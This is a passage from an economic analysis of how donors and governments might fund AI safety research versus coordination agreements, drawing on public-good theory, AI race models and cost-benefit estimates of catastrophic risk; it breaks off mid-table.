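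The order in which countries commit matters too. Take two countries with Bs of $3 billion and $2 billion. If they decide at the same time, the first spends $3 billion. If the first can commit in advance to spending nothing, the second spends $2 billion and the first is much better off. Varian shows that letting one party move first never raises total spending and sometimes lowers it. Talks that invite countries to announce their budgets one at a time could therefore do some harm.

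### Best-shot, weakest-link and additive goods

The analysis so far has assumed that only the sum of everyone's spending matters. Economists call a good of this kind additive, or a summation good, and Jack Hirshleifer contrasted it in 1983 with best-shot and weakest-link goods. AI safety includes all three. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives an example of each: discovering new verification methods is a best-shot good, basic safety capacity in every country that develops or uses AI is a weakest-link good, and shared assessment standards, which need everyone's combined effort, are an additive good.

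The volume of testing is probably the most clearly additive part of safety research. Ten thousand hours of testing find about as many faults whether one country or five pay for them, provided that the testers share results and don't repeat one another's work. The n-country model applies directly here, so a gift does badly where governments already fund testing, while an agreement does well.

A published method is closer to a best-shot good. No government would pay alone for the first section's $100 million method, which is worth $40 million to each of ten countries. A donor with $100 million can buy it outright. A donor with slightly over $60 million can offer that sum on the condition that one country pays the rest, just under $40 million, which makes c about −0.67. Neither case requires a treaty. But a country that valued the method at $150 million would have reason to pay for it unaided,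 so the donor would mostly be saving that country money.

Barrett's example of a best-shot good is the polio vaccine. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded the research behind both main vaccines, which the whole world then used. Barrett also judges that the vaccine was worth more to the United States alone than it cost. Under the model, the American government might therefore have paid if the charity had not, so the charity may only have brought the vaccines forward by some years. Coordination matters more for projects too expensive for any single funder, such as CERN.

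Researchers disagree about how badly countries undersupply best-shot goods. Barrett thinks that goods which arrive in one piece, like a vaccine, are usually easier to supply than goods that build up gradually. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predict that free riding is greatest for best-shot goods, and their experiments support this. The findings probably differ because a single eager country will act, while several equally eager countries may each wait for another to do so. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* makes a similar point about defence against asteroids. Several states would each gain enough to justify paying for it alone, but their leaders would rather another state paid.

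Research is also less of a best-shot good before the discovery than after it, because nobody knows which team will succeed. If each team independently has a 5% chance of finding a method, ten teams have a 40% chance between them and twenty have a 64% chance. The chance of success then depends on the total number of attempts, as for an additive good, and governments can again cut back when a donor pays for more. Dividing up the research topics can also help by preventing duplicate attempts.

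Adoption by every developer is closer to a weakest-link good. In the five-country example, each country's benefit now depends on the lowest spending of any country. No country wants to spend more than the others, since the surplus would be wasted, but each will match them up to $2 billion. Any common level from zero to $2 billion is therefore stable. The best level is $2 billion each, and countries can reach it without punishing anyone, because a country that cut its spending would lower its own safety. Each country only needs to be confident that the others will spend $2 billion too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that AI governance as a whole may be this kind of assurance problem.

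The least willing country sets the level for all. If four countries have a B of $2 billion and the fifth has a B of $0.5 billion, all five spend $0.5 billion. A gift to any of the first four is wasted, and so is a gift of $0.5 billion to the fifth, because its government withdraws the same amount. But a gift of $2 billion to the fifth lifts it to the best level, and the other four then raise their spending by $1.5 billion each, so total spending rises by $7.5 billion. Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as members with differing costs join, since a larger group is more likely to include a member with very high costs of care. The spread of advanced AI to more developers would have this effect.

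A pooled research fund does little for adoption, and a minimum requirement that covers only the parties that agree to it does not help either. Varian's analysis suggests using legal standards instead. If a court sets a level of due care and makes any party that falls below it pay for the damage, each party has reason to meet the standard as long as the others do. A donor could fund work on such a standard, which would probably cost far less than subsidising every party that lags behind.

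The ranking of the two uses of money therefore changes with the type of good:

| Type of good | Example in AI safety | A direct gift | A spending agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, governments paying | Testing that governments fund | Largely offset | Can raise the total several times over |
| Additive, governments not paying | Testing that no government funds | Adds in full | Adds money if the members' combined benefit exceeds the cost |
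| Best-shot, one country would pay alone | A cheap and valuable method | Mostly saves that country money | Adds little |
| Best-shot, no country would pay alone | An expensive method | Adds in full if the donor can afford the project | Needed if no donor can afford it |
| Weakest-link | Adoption by every developer | Works only where effort is lowest | Works if it includes the least careful developers |

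### Responsibility and unequal capacity

Blomquist and colleagues support the public-good framing with reservations. They worry mainly that describing safety as everybody's job could weaken the clear moral argument that the few companies and states building the most advanced systems should make them safe. They would rather build on national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear safety, where the accident at Three Mile Island led to American improvements that later contributed to international standards. They add that an international agreement wastes effort if individual companies can do the work effectively on their own.

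The second conclusion concerns unequal capacity. Most countries bear the risks of advanced AI but have no say in how companies build it, and many lack the staff and computing power to test it. Poorer countries may also fear that safety requirements will slow their development. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with climate negotiations, where countries agreed on "common but differentiated responsibilities", and want any global framework to include training and knowledge transfer. Under the weakest-link model, rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for this, at least where poorer countries' systems could endanger everyone.

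Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues regard incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms as fairly separate from capability, but not alignment or reliability research. In the model, a capability gain works like a warm glow because it is a private benefit to whoever pays for the research. Companies will fund such research without help and won't cut back much when a donor funds it too. They also have a reason to keep the results secret, and a secret method is no longer a public good. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that companies may invest less if others expect them to share their advances while bearing the costs.

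These claims rest on argument rather than measurement. Blomquist and colleagues themselves list as an open question how far the language of global public goods has led anyone to act together.

### The value of B and what governments believe

The model's dollar figures all follow from the assumption that B is $2 billion. The theory doesn't show whether the true figure is $20 million or $200 billion, and calibrated cost-benefit studies give widely different answers.

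The theory also assumes that governments know what safety is worth to them, but political support can disappear quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 US executive order that required developers of powerful models to share safety information with the government. The requirement ended after the administration changed, although the risk to Americans had not.

If the true B is $2 billion but all five governments act as though it were $0.2 billion, they spend a total of $0.2 billion without coordination and would agree to spend only $1 billion with it. The best total is still $10 billion. A $0.5 billion gift displaces their $0.2 billion, so total spending rises by $0.3 billion. If the governments see no benefit, they spend nothing and have no reason to sign an agreement, so only direct research funding works. Convincing a single government of the true value would raise the total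 to $2 billion without an agreement, because that government would then pay for the research by itself.

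## Theory: what safety money does in a race

In the public-good models, a country gains from other countries' safety spending and loses nothing when they do well. But AI developers are also rivals. A company that takes more care may finish behind a competitor, and a company whose systems have become safer may decide to go faster. Rivalry therefore affects both uses of a donor's money: developers can speed up in response to safety research, undoing part of the good a grant does, and an agreement has to overcome each party's fear of being the only one to keep it.

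Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams decide once how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), disaster becomes more likely in that model when competition is intense or when teams know a lot about one another's progress. The model takes each team's ability as given, so it cannot show what money would do. Later models let developers choose how much to spend or how fast to go.

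### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If a developer puts x units into performance and y units into safety, its performance p and safety s are

p = B × x^β

s = A × y^α / p^θ.

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly its output grows with computing power. θ is the safety tax. If θ is 1, a system that performs twice as well is half as safe for the same safety effort. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect safety, and if θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier. s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. A disaster destroys the prize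 and hurts everyone.

Suppose computing becomes cheaper and two identical developers each double both kinds of effort. Performance rises by a factor of 2^β, and safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), so safety improves only if θ is below α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of avoiding disaster starts at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. That chance rises to about 78% if θ is 0.5 but falls to about 72% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find the same cutoff when developers can change how they divide their computing, though they solved the model by computer for many sets of numbers and did not prove the result in general.

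A donor who gives AI companies free computing is in this position, because nothing obliges the companies to use it for safety. Giving it to only one company doesn't reliably help either. A moderate subsidy can raise the risk by intensifying the race, while a very large one makes disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised company can turn to safety. The result for a very large subsidy assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. If better performance is valuable in itself, the leader has a reason to keep improving it.

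Subsidising the most careful developer is not always wise either. Its rival may cut back on safety to keep up, and this can outweigh the extra care from the subsidy. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the more careful developer is reliably better than helping its rival only if the rival thinks safety is very easy and the winner alone can cause a disaster.

A grant for safety research works differently from cheap computing because it raises A by making safety easier. Jensen and colleagues do not study this case, but their equations can be applied to it. Take two identical developers with α at 0.5 and no safety tax, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A discovery that doubles A would cut this chance to 5.3% if they kept spending as before. But each now gains less from its own safety effort and reduces it, so the chance falls only to 6.3%, which cancels about 22% of the gain.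 They also spend slightly more on performance, because the prize is more likely to survive. With a positive safety tax, this extra performance would cancel more of the gain.

Research could also lower the safety tax, θ, for instance by finding a safety method that doesn't slow a system down. Computing is likely to keep getting cheaper whatever donors do, and in the model this makes AI safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if it is above. A method that moves θ below that cutoff would therefore have a lasting benefit.

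### When rivals slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, and the risk either stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A firm that stops above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

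Let a be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it develops at full speed, and b the rate at which they shrink when its rival does, with a larger than b. If both firms race, their profits grow at a − b until disaster strikes. If both pace themselves, keeping exactly to the threshold, profits grow at only g(a − b) but there is no risk. Pacing therefore costs each firm

(1 − g)(a − b)

in growth, and the firms prefer it only if the hazard of racing, the chance of disaster per year, is higher than this. A firm that slows down while its rival races on loses more, (1 − g)a, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. These two amounts divide the possible outcomes into three:

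- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms race and cannot keep up a permanent pace together.
- If it is between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
- If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the risk depends on the size of the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace the hazard with a single number that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold.

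The model takes g as given and leaves out who pays for safety. Safety research can be interpreted as raising g, and coordination as changing the firms' speeds. This interpretation fits the model well and gives a definite answer about how the two interact. In this invented example, a is 20% a year, b is 10%, the discount rate is 30%, and the hazard is 3% a year at any distance above the threshold.

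| Speed of safety progress, g | Pacing possible from a hazard of | Racing breaks down above a hazard of | Outcome at a 3% hazard | Longest concealment that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | Racing | None |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 5% | Racing or pacing | About 1 year |
| 0.8 | 2% | 4% | Racing or pacing | About 3 years |
| 0.9 | 1% | 2% | Pacing | Any length |

Faster safety progress thus makes restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh explain that it makes racing less dangerous, which tempts firms to race, but also reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions about risk, the second effect is larger. But safety research alone cannot always prevent racing. If the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

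The benefit of research also depends on whether firms are racing or pacing themselves. Racing firms are already at full speed, so they cannot respond to better safety by going faster. If the hazard is proportional to the gap, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the danger that builds up over any period by a fifth. Firms that pace themselves already face no danger, so a research grant that raises g lets them develop faster but doesn't make them safer.

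Coordination work helps most in the middle range, where both firms would be better off pacing but each needs to believe that the other will too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, but that is enough to make it race. Talks that changed what the firms expected of each other could move them from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one without paying either of them. The firms can then sustain the agreement by threatening to race again if anyone departs from it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this kind of pacing in September 2026. But if the firms are already far above the threshold, they lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing.

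### Hidden capabilities and public warnings

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the capability. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build by racing secretly before its rival reacts. Firms can pace at every lag when the hazard is high, only up to a maximum lag when it is intermediate, and not at all when it is low. In the table above, this maximum rises from about one year to about three when g rises from 0.75 to 0.8, so better safety research also makes an agreement less dependent on inspection. A donor could shorten the lag by funding independent evaluators who work inside the companies, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

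Information about rivals therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model but does harm in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, probably because of timing. In the latter, teams choose a safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by choosing a lower one. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond if the other breaks the agreement, which gives both a reason to keep it.

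Safety research can also reveal a laboratory's progress by accident, because a public warning about a dangerous capability shows that the laboratory has a model advanced enough to have it. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), such a warning helps defenders fix the problem but may lead a rival to make its next big investment sooner. The laboratories with the most to lose from a rival's speeding up stay silent more often. If a laboratory's only reward for warning the public is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, because it would not otherwise take the chance of provoking a rival.

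Outside money removes this guarantee. In Ding's numerical example, warnings reduce the chance of an accident by 0.020 percentage points without a subsidy and by 0.039 points with the best subsidy, but a large enough subsidy makes an accident more likely than it would be without warnings. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works better. With a fairly generous subsidy, the channel cuts the chance that a public warning provokes a rival from 61% to 8% and increases the reduction in accident risk from 0.024 to 0.159 points. A donor who wants laboratories to share dangerous findings should probably fund such a channel before funding publicity.

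### How much of a safety gain a race gives back

Most race models give only the direction of the response to better safety, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also estimates its size. In its model, three laboratories race through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing among customers, safety research and capabilities research. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but the laboratories also spend more months at each level.

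Gan sets the baseline so that the laboratories put half their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the pace stayed the same, the risk would fall to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster development cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. These calculations hold each laboratory's own safety share fixed, so they leave out the kind of cut in safety effort that Jensen and colleagues' equations imply.

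The race is fast because each laboratory bears only part of the danger it adds and hopes to win customers from the others. A single laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while the three acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. A common rule on capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%. If only one laboratory followed the rule, the others would slow down somewhat and the risk would fall to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as under the common rule.

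This model's closest equivalent to a spending floor is a rule that raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing, which lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The rule does not slow the laboratories down, because they take the extra computing from their customers and raise capability research to 75%, the most that the rule allows. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the risk to 4%. Under these assumptions, coordinating restraint therefore reduces risk much more than coordinating spending. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it would not slow the race in the model either.

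These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also assumed how fast laboratories race, then set how strongly the contest rewards a head start to produce that speed. The results therefore show what follows if laboratories race this hard, but are not evidence that they do.

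A donor can still add the offset to the break-even equation. Let o be the share of a safety gain that faster development undoes. If the agreement covers only spending, members keep racing, so o reduces the value of research on both sides of the equation and cancels out. If the agreement also limits speed, o applies only to the direct grant. In that case, an o of 0.3 lowers the break-even probability in the $10 million example from 0.32 to 0.22 percentage points, before counting the benefit of slower development.

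### Ordinary accidents and market incentives

Competition does not always reduce safety effort. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. When the model gives bad advice, the business loses money, so safety training lowers its costs and helps it compete. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes these businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of a safer model.

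The businesses also cut their own safety training by as much as the supplier adds, as in the neutrality theorem. A gift to the supplier therefore makes the businesses' models no safer until the supplier alone provides more training than the businesses want. A subsidy to the businesses would increase total safety training immediately.

Tsoy's more favourable view of competition depends on two assumptions. The first is that accidents are small and harm the business whose model caused them, so a careless business loses customers and profits. The second is that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, so there is no safety tax. In the race models, a catastrophe hits everyone, and being safer often means being slower. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the two kinds of model do not contradict each other. A donor worried about catastrophe can expect companies to pay to prevent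 everyday failures, and should look for work that companies have no commercial reason to do.

### Whether greater danger deters a race

One might expect that rivals would hold back if a disaster were terrible enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, the disaster costs both players the same amount, C, regardless of who deployed it. With an investment cost of I and a probability π that the system is safe, the payoffs from a prize worth V are

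first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)C − I

second: −(1 − π)C.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. A player would rather be first whenever V is above I/π, however large C is. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V is above

[I + (1 − π)C] / π.

With an investment of $100 billion, a disaster that costs each player $1 trillion and a 50% chance of safety, players deploy once the prize is worth $200 billion, although they should expect to lose money unless it is worth $1.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A worse disaster raises the second value but not the first.

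By Tan's formulas, safety research that raises the chance of safety to 80% narrows this range to between $125 billion and $375 billion and leads players to deploy for a smaller prize. Research at a single laboratory could increase the rush to deploy, because a player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has another reason to deploy first.

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave these payoffs unchanged. Two changes to the payoffs could work. The first is to make players post a deposit, which they forfeit if they deploy an uncertified system. The deposit would have to be twice the disaster's cost to one player to fully align the players' interests with society's. Tan admits this is impossible for a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits help. The second is to guarantee the runner-up a share of the prize. In the example, the share would have to be about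 45% when the chance of safety is 50%, and 40% when it is 80%.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from a model in which two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Pausing is completely safe, but the winner of a race has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence. They measure the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and technical uncertainty is low, their formulas imply that a state will pause if its rival does once this harm is above about 1.6, and will pause even if its rival races once it is above about 8.9. Between the two figures the states mainly need to trust each other, and below 1.6 they race. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which it pauses and the other tries to catch up.

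The paper argues that governments are coming to see a catastrophe as worse, and cites expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of national safety institutes from 2023 onwards. The thresholds depend on how governments weigh a catastrophe against victory, which none of this evidence shows. Some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

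The models differ on deterrence because they differ on what happens when a player waits. In Tan's model, the rival then deploys a system that is just as unsafe, so waiting protects nobody. In the other two models, restraint by both sides removes the danger, so a greater danger makes restraint more attractive. Tan defends the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway by saying that the race is already under way and the rival will accelerate by default. A donor who agrees should doubt that talks about a pause will achieve much, while one who thinks rivals would respond to each other's restraint has a reason to fund those talks.

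The models agree more closely on the benefits of sharing the prize. In Tan's model, sharing it raises the point at which players deploy. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the cost at which both sides can sustain a pause from about 1.6 to 0.8. In Gan's model, halving the contested share of the industry's value cuts the risk from 75% to 49%. Work on how countries or companies might share the gains from AI therefore looks promising under quite different assumptions. This kind of coordination involves neither safety spending nor a direct limit on speed.

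### When research and coordination help each other

An agreement can make safety research more useful because developers may refuse to adopt a method that slows them down unless their rivals adopt it too. Suppose two companies each have a 50% chance of winning a prize, and the winner's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize. A new safety method halves the risk of disaster, but a company that uses it alone has only a 40% chance of winning. Its expected share of the prize would fall from 45% to 38%, so it doesn't adopt the method. If both companies use the method, each expects 47.5%, more than the original 45%. But either could then raise its expected share to 54% by dropping the method, so they need an enforceable agreement.

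In this example, research and coordination do no good unless the research produces a safety method and the coordination produces an agreement to use it. Economists call such investments complements because each raises the return on the other. If an agreement has a 10% chance, the method's expected benefit is only a tenth of its potential benefit. Each percentage point that coordination work adds to that chance is worth more if researchers have already produced several good methods.

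Further research can also make the agreement unnecessary. If engineers improve the method so that a company using it alone wins 48% of the time, its expected share is 45.6%, slightly more than without the method. Each company then adopts it whatever the other does. Without an agreement, a donor may do better by reducing how much existing safety methods hurt a company's chance of winning than by finding stronger methods that nobody will use.

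Safety research can also support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing and lets an agreement survive even if violations stay hidden for longer. In Gan's model, delay has no value without safety research, because the laboratories would spend more months in danger and learn nothing. If a pause is useful only for the research done during it, the pause and the research programme are each worth little alone.

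The opposite can also happen. Roussel and colleagues do not draw this conclusion themselves, but their formulas imply that if the chance of catastrophe in a race fell from 15% to 5%, the cost needed to sustain a mutual pause would rise from about 1.6 to 2.9 times the value of winning. The cost at which a state would pause even while its rival races would fall from about 8.9 to 5.2 times that value, because in their model a safer race also gives less of a speed advantage. So safer racing makes a mutual pause harder to sustain but can make a state more willing to pause alone.

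This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's result mainly because the two models differ in how safety research affects those who hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can develop faster without danger when safety improves. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause is already perfectly safe, so better research cannot make it safer and only makes racing less frightening. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits an agreement that lets development continue as safety allows, while Roussel and colleagues' fits a complete halt.

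Even when research supports an agreement, it may do less good once the agreement exists. In Gan's model, a 25% improvement in safety research lowers the risk by about nine percentage points in a race, but by about one under a common rule, because the rule has already removed most of the risk. Research and restraint are substitutes in this model, so a donor who expects strong limits on speed has less reason to fund research, while one who expects unused safety methods to be the main obstacle has more reason to.

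### What uncalibrated models cannot decide

Whether cheaper computing makes AI safer depends on whether θ is above α/β, and nobody has measured θ for advanced systems. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow. This evidence is only suggestive, because it concerns chatbots and model size, not the computing that developers use for safety.

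Fudenberg and Koh's results depend just as heavily on the hazard. With g at 0.75 in the earlier example, if the hazard is 2% a year, the firms race whatever a donor does to encourage talks. At 3% talks could change the outcome, and at 6% racing is no longer an equilibrium. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by much more than this. At 3%, the value of coordination work also depends on which of the two equilibria the firms will choose, which the model does not determine.

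The models also do not link grants to their parameters, so they do not show how much $10 million of research would raise g or A, or how far a series of meetings would change a rival's expectations. A donor can use them to judge the likely sign of the terms o and e in a given situation, but needs other evidence for their size. The models also treat each company or state as a single rational player. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments are made up of people with their own contests to win, such as the next election, and may turn down an agreement that would benefit the country.

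## Calibrated estimates of how much safety spending is worth

How much a government would spend on safety in its own interest depends on B, the value of safety to its citizens. The theory doesn't give a value for B, but several studies estimate it with the methods governments use to judge road safety and pollution rules. The estimates are also relevant to v, the fall in risk per dollar of research.

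### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next two decades, the country could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year to remove it.

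During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones gives this rough comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to give up.

Since no amount of money may remove the whole risk, Jones builds a model of how well spending works. Let δ be the chance of extinction with no spending, φ the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and ξ the share of the removable part that a full year's GDP would remove. After a country has spent z years' worth of GDP, the risk is

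δ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^z].

In the baseline, δ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and the country has ten years to spend before the danger arrives. A full year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones then finds the share of GDP at which another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption, and changes one assumption at a time:

| Scenario | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
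|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

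Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these runs.

### A problem with the units

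These shares are hard to reconcile with the value of life Jones uses. In the baseline, the country spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, a total of about $134,000 per person, to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The calculation appears to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk but only one year in the cost.

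With a ten-year period, correcting this has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% then applies to an initial risk of 10%, and the 8.3% to a risk of 5%. At a risk of 1%, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, any spending would be worthwhile in only about one in six of the random runs.

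The case for heavy spending therefore depends much more on the size of the risk than the published results suggest. It still holds if the risk is as high as in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, where the median estimate was 5% or 10% depending on the question. At a 1% risk, a government that gives weight to one future generation would still be justified in spending about 5% of GDP a year. For someone who counts only people alive today, a 1% risk justifies heavy spending only if the money reduces the risk more effectively than Jones assumes.

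### An ordinary cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assume more effective spending. They consider a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They put the chance of one in the next decade at about 1.85%, based on published estimates, mainly those of philosopher Toby Ord. This gives the average American roughly a 1% risk of dying in one, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

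Shulman and Thornley then assume that the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying if a catastrophe happens is at least 5/9, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If all the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today, well above the cost. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit.

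Most of these choices are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. The benefits are over 20 times the costs with that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate.

The AI spending in the package would pay for itself even if it reduced the risk only slightly. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to the United States, $10 billion of safety work breaks even by cutting it by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the effect of the AI spending separately, so their calculation doesn't show that it would achieve this reduction.

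The argument does not depend on concern for foreigners or distant generations, unlike the usual longtermist case, which rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist case would justify sacrifices that voters would never accept, whereas American agencies already apply cost-benefit tests to major regulations.

### What a planner for all humanity would pay

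*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) has the largest figures. In its model, a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity compares a risky future under transformative AI, meaning AI that does all valuable work better than people, with a future in which the risk is completely removed but people give up a fixed share of consumption every year forever. In one case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction as soon as it takes over the main economic and political decisions. If humanity survives this, AI has a 1% chance of turning out to be uncorrectable and causing extinction 50 years later. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid both risks.

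The arithmetic is simplest for the immediate risk alone. Let p be the chance of extinction, C today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence, g the growth rate and r the discount rate. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the planner would pay a share of

1 − exp[−p × (ln C + g/r)].

At a growth rate of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, this payment comes to 87.5% for a 10% risk and 19% for a 1% risk. It is large because AI makes the economy grow very fast forever, so extinction would destroy an extremely rich future.

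The published figures imply that consumption, C, is about 47,000 times subsistence, which is implausible. If people today consume 50 times subsistence, the lowest estimate for the pair of 1% risks falls from about 12% of consumption to about 5%. That is still a large sum, but the 1% risks apply only once AI has taken over, so someone who doubts that this will happen would pay much less today.

If Growiec and Prettner's planner has more typical attitudes to risk, it gains little from becoming extremely rich. At the same growth and discount rates, the planner would then build transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. This supports coordinating restraint more directly than it supports safety spending, because the planner would rather not build the system than pay for research that leaves the risk above that level.

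### The two parts of the shortfall

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, takes the point of view of one country. If they are right, a self-interested United States should already spend heavily on safety without any treaty, so free riding cannot be the only reason governments spend too little. Part of the shortfall is that governments spend less than their own interest justifies. The rest is that each government's own interest justifies less spending than the world's interest does.

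Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimate, the benefit to the United States is worth $646 billion, so the measure is too expensive for the country to fund alone, but it would be worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost.

A simple calculation can separate the two parts. Suppose each doubling of AI safety spending, sustained for a decade, lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.011 percentage points. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a doubling is then worth about $7 billion a year to Americans, and under logarithmic returns the United States should keep increasing its spending until the total reaches $10 billion a year. If Americans receive a quarter of the world's benefit, the best total for the world is $40 billion a year. Suppose also that actual spending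 is only $1 billion a year because every government acts as though safety were worth a tenth of its true value. In the table, persuasion means that governments learn the true value, and an agreement means that they choose the total that is jointly best for them, given what they believe.

| Change | Total safety spending a year | Net gain to the world a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | – |
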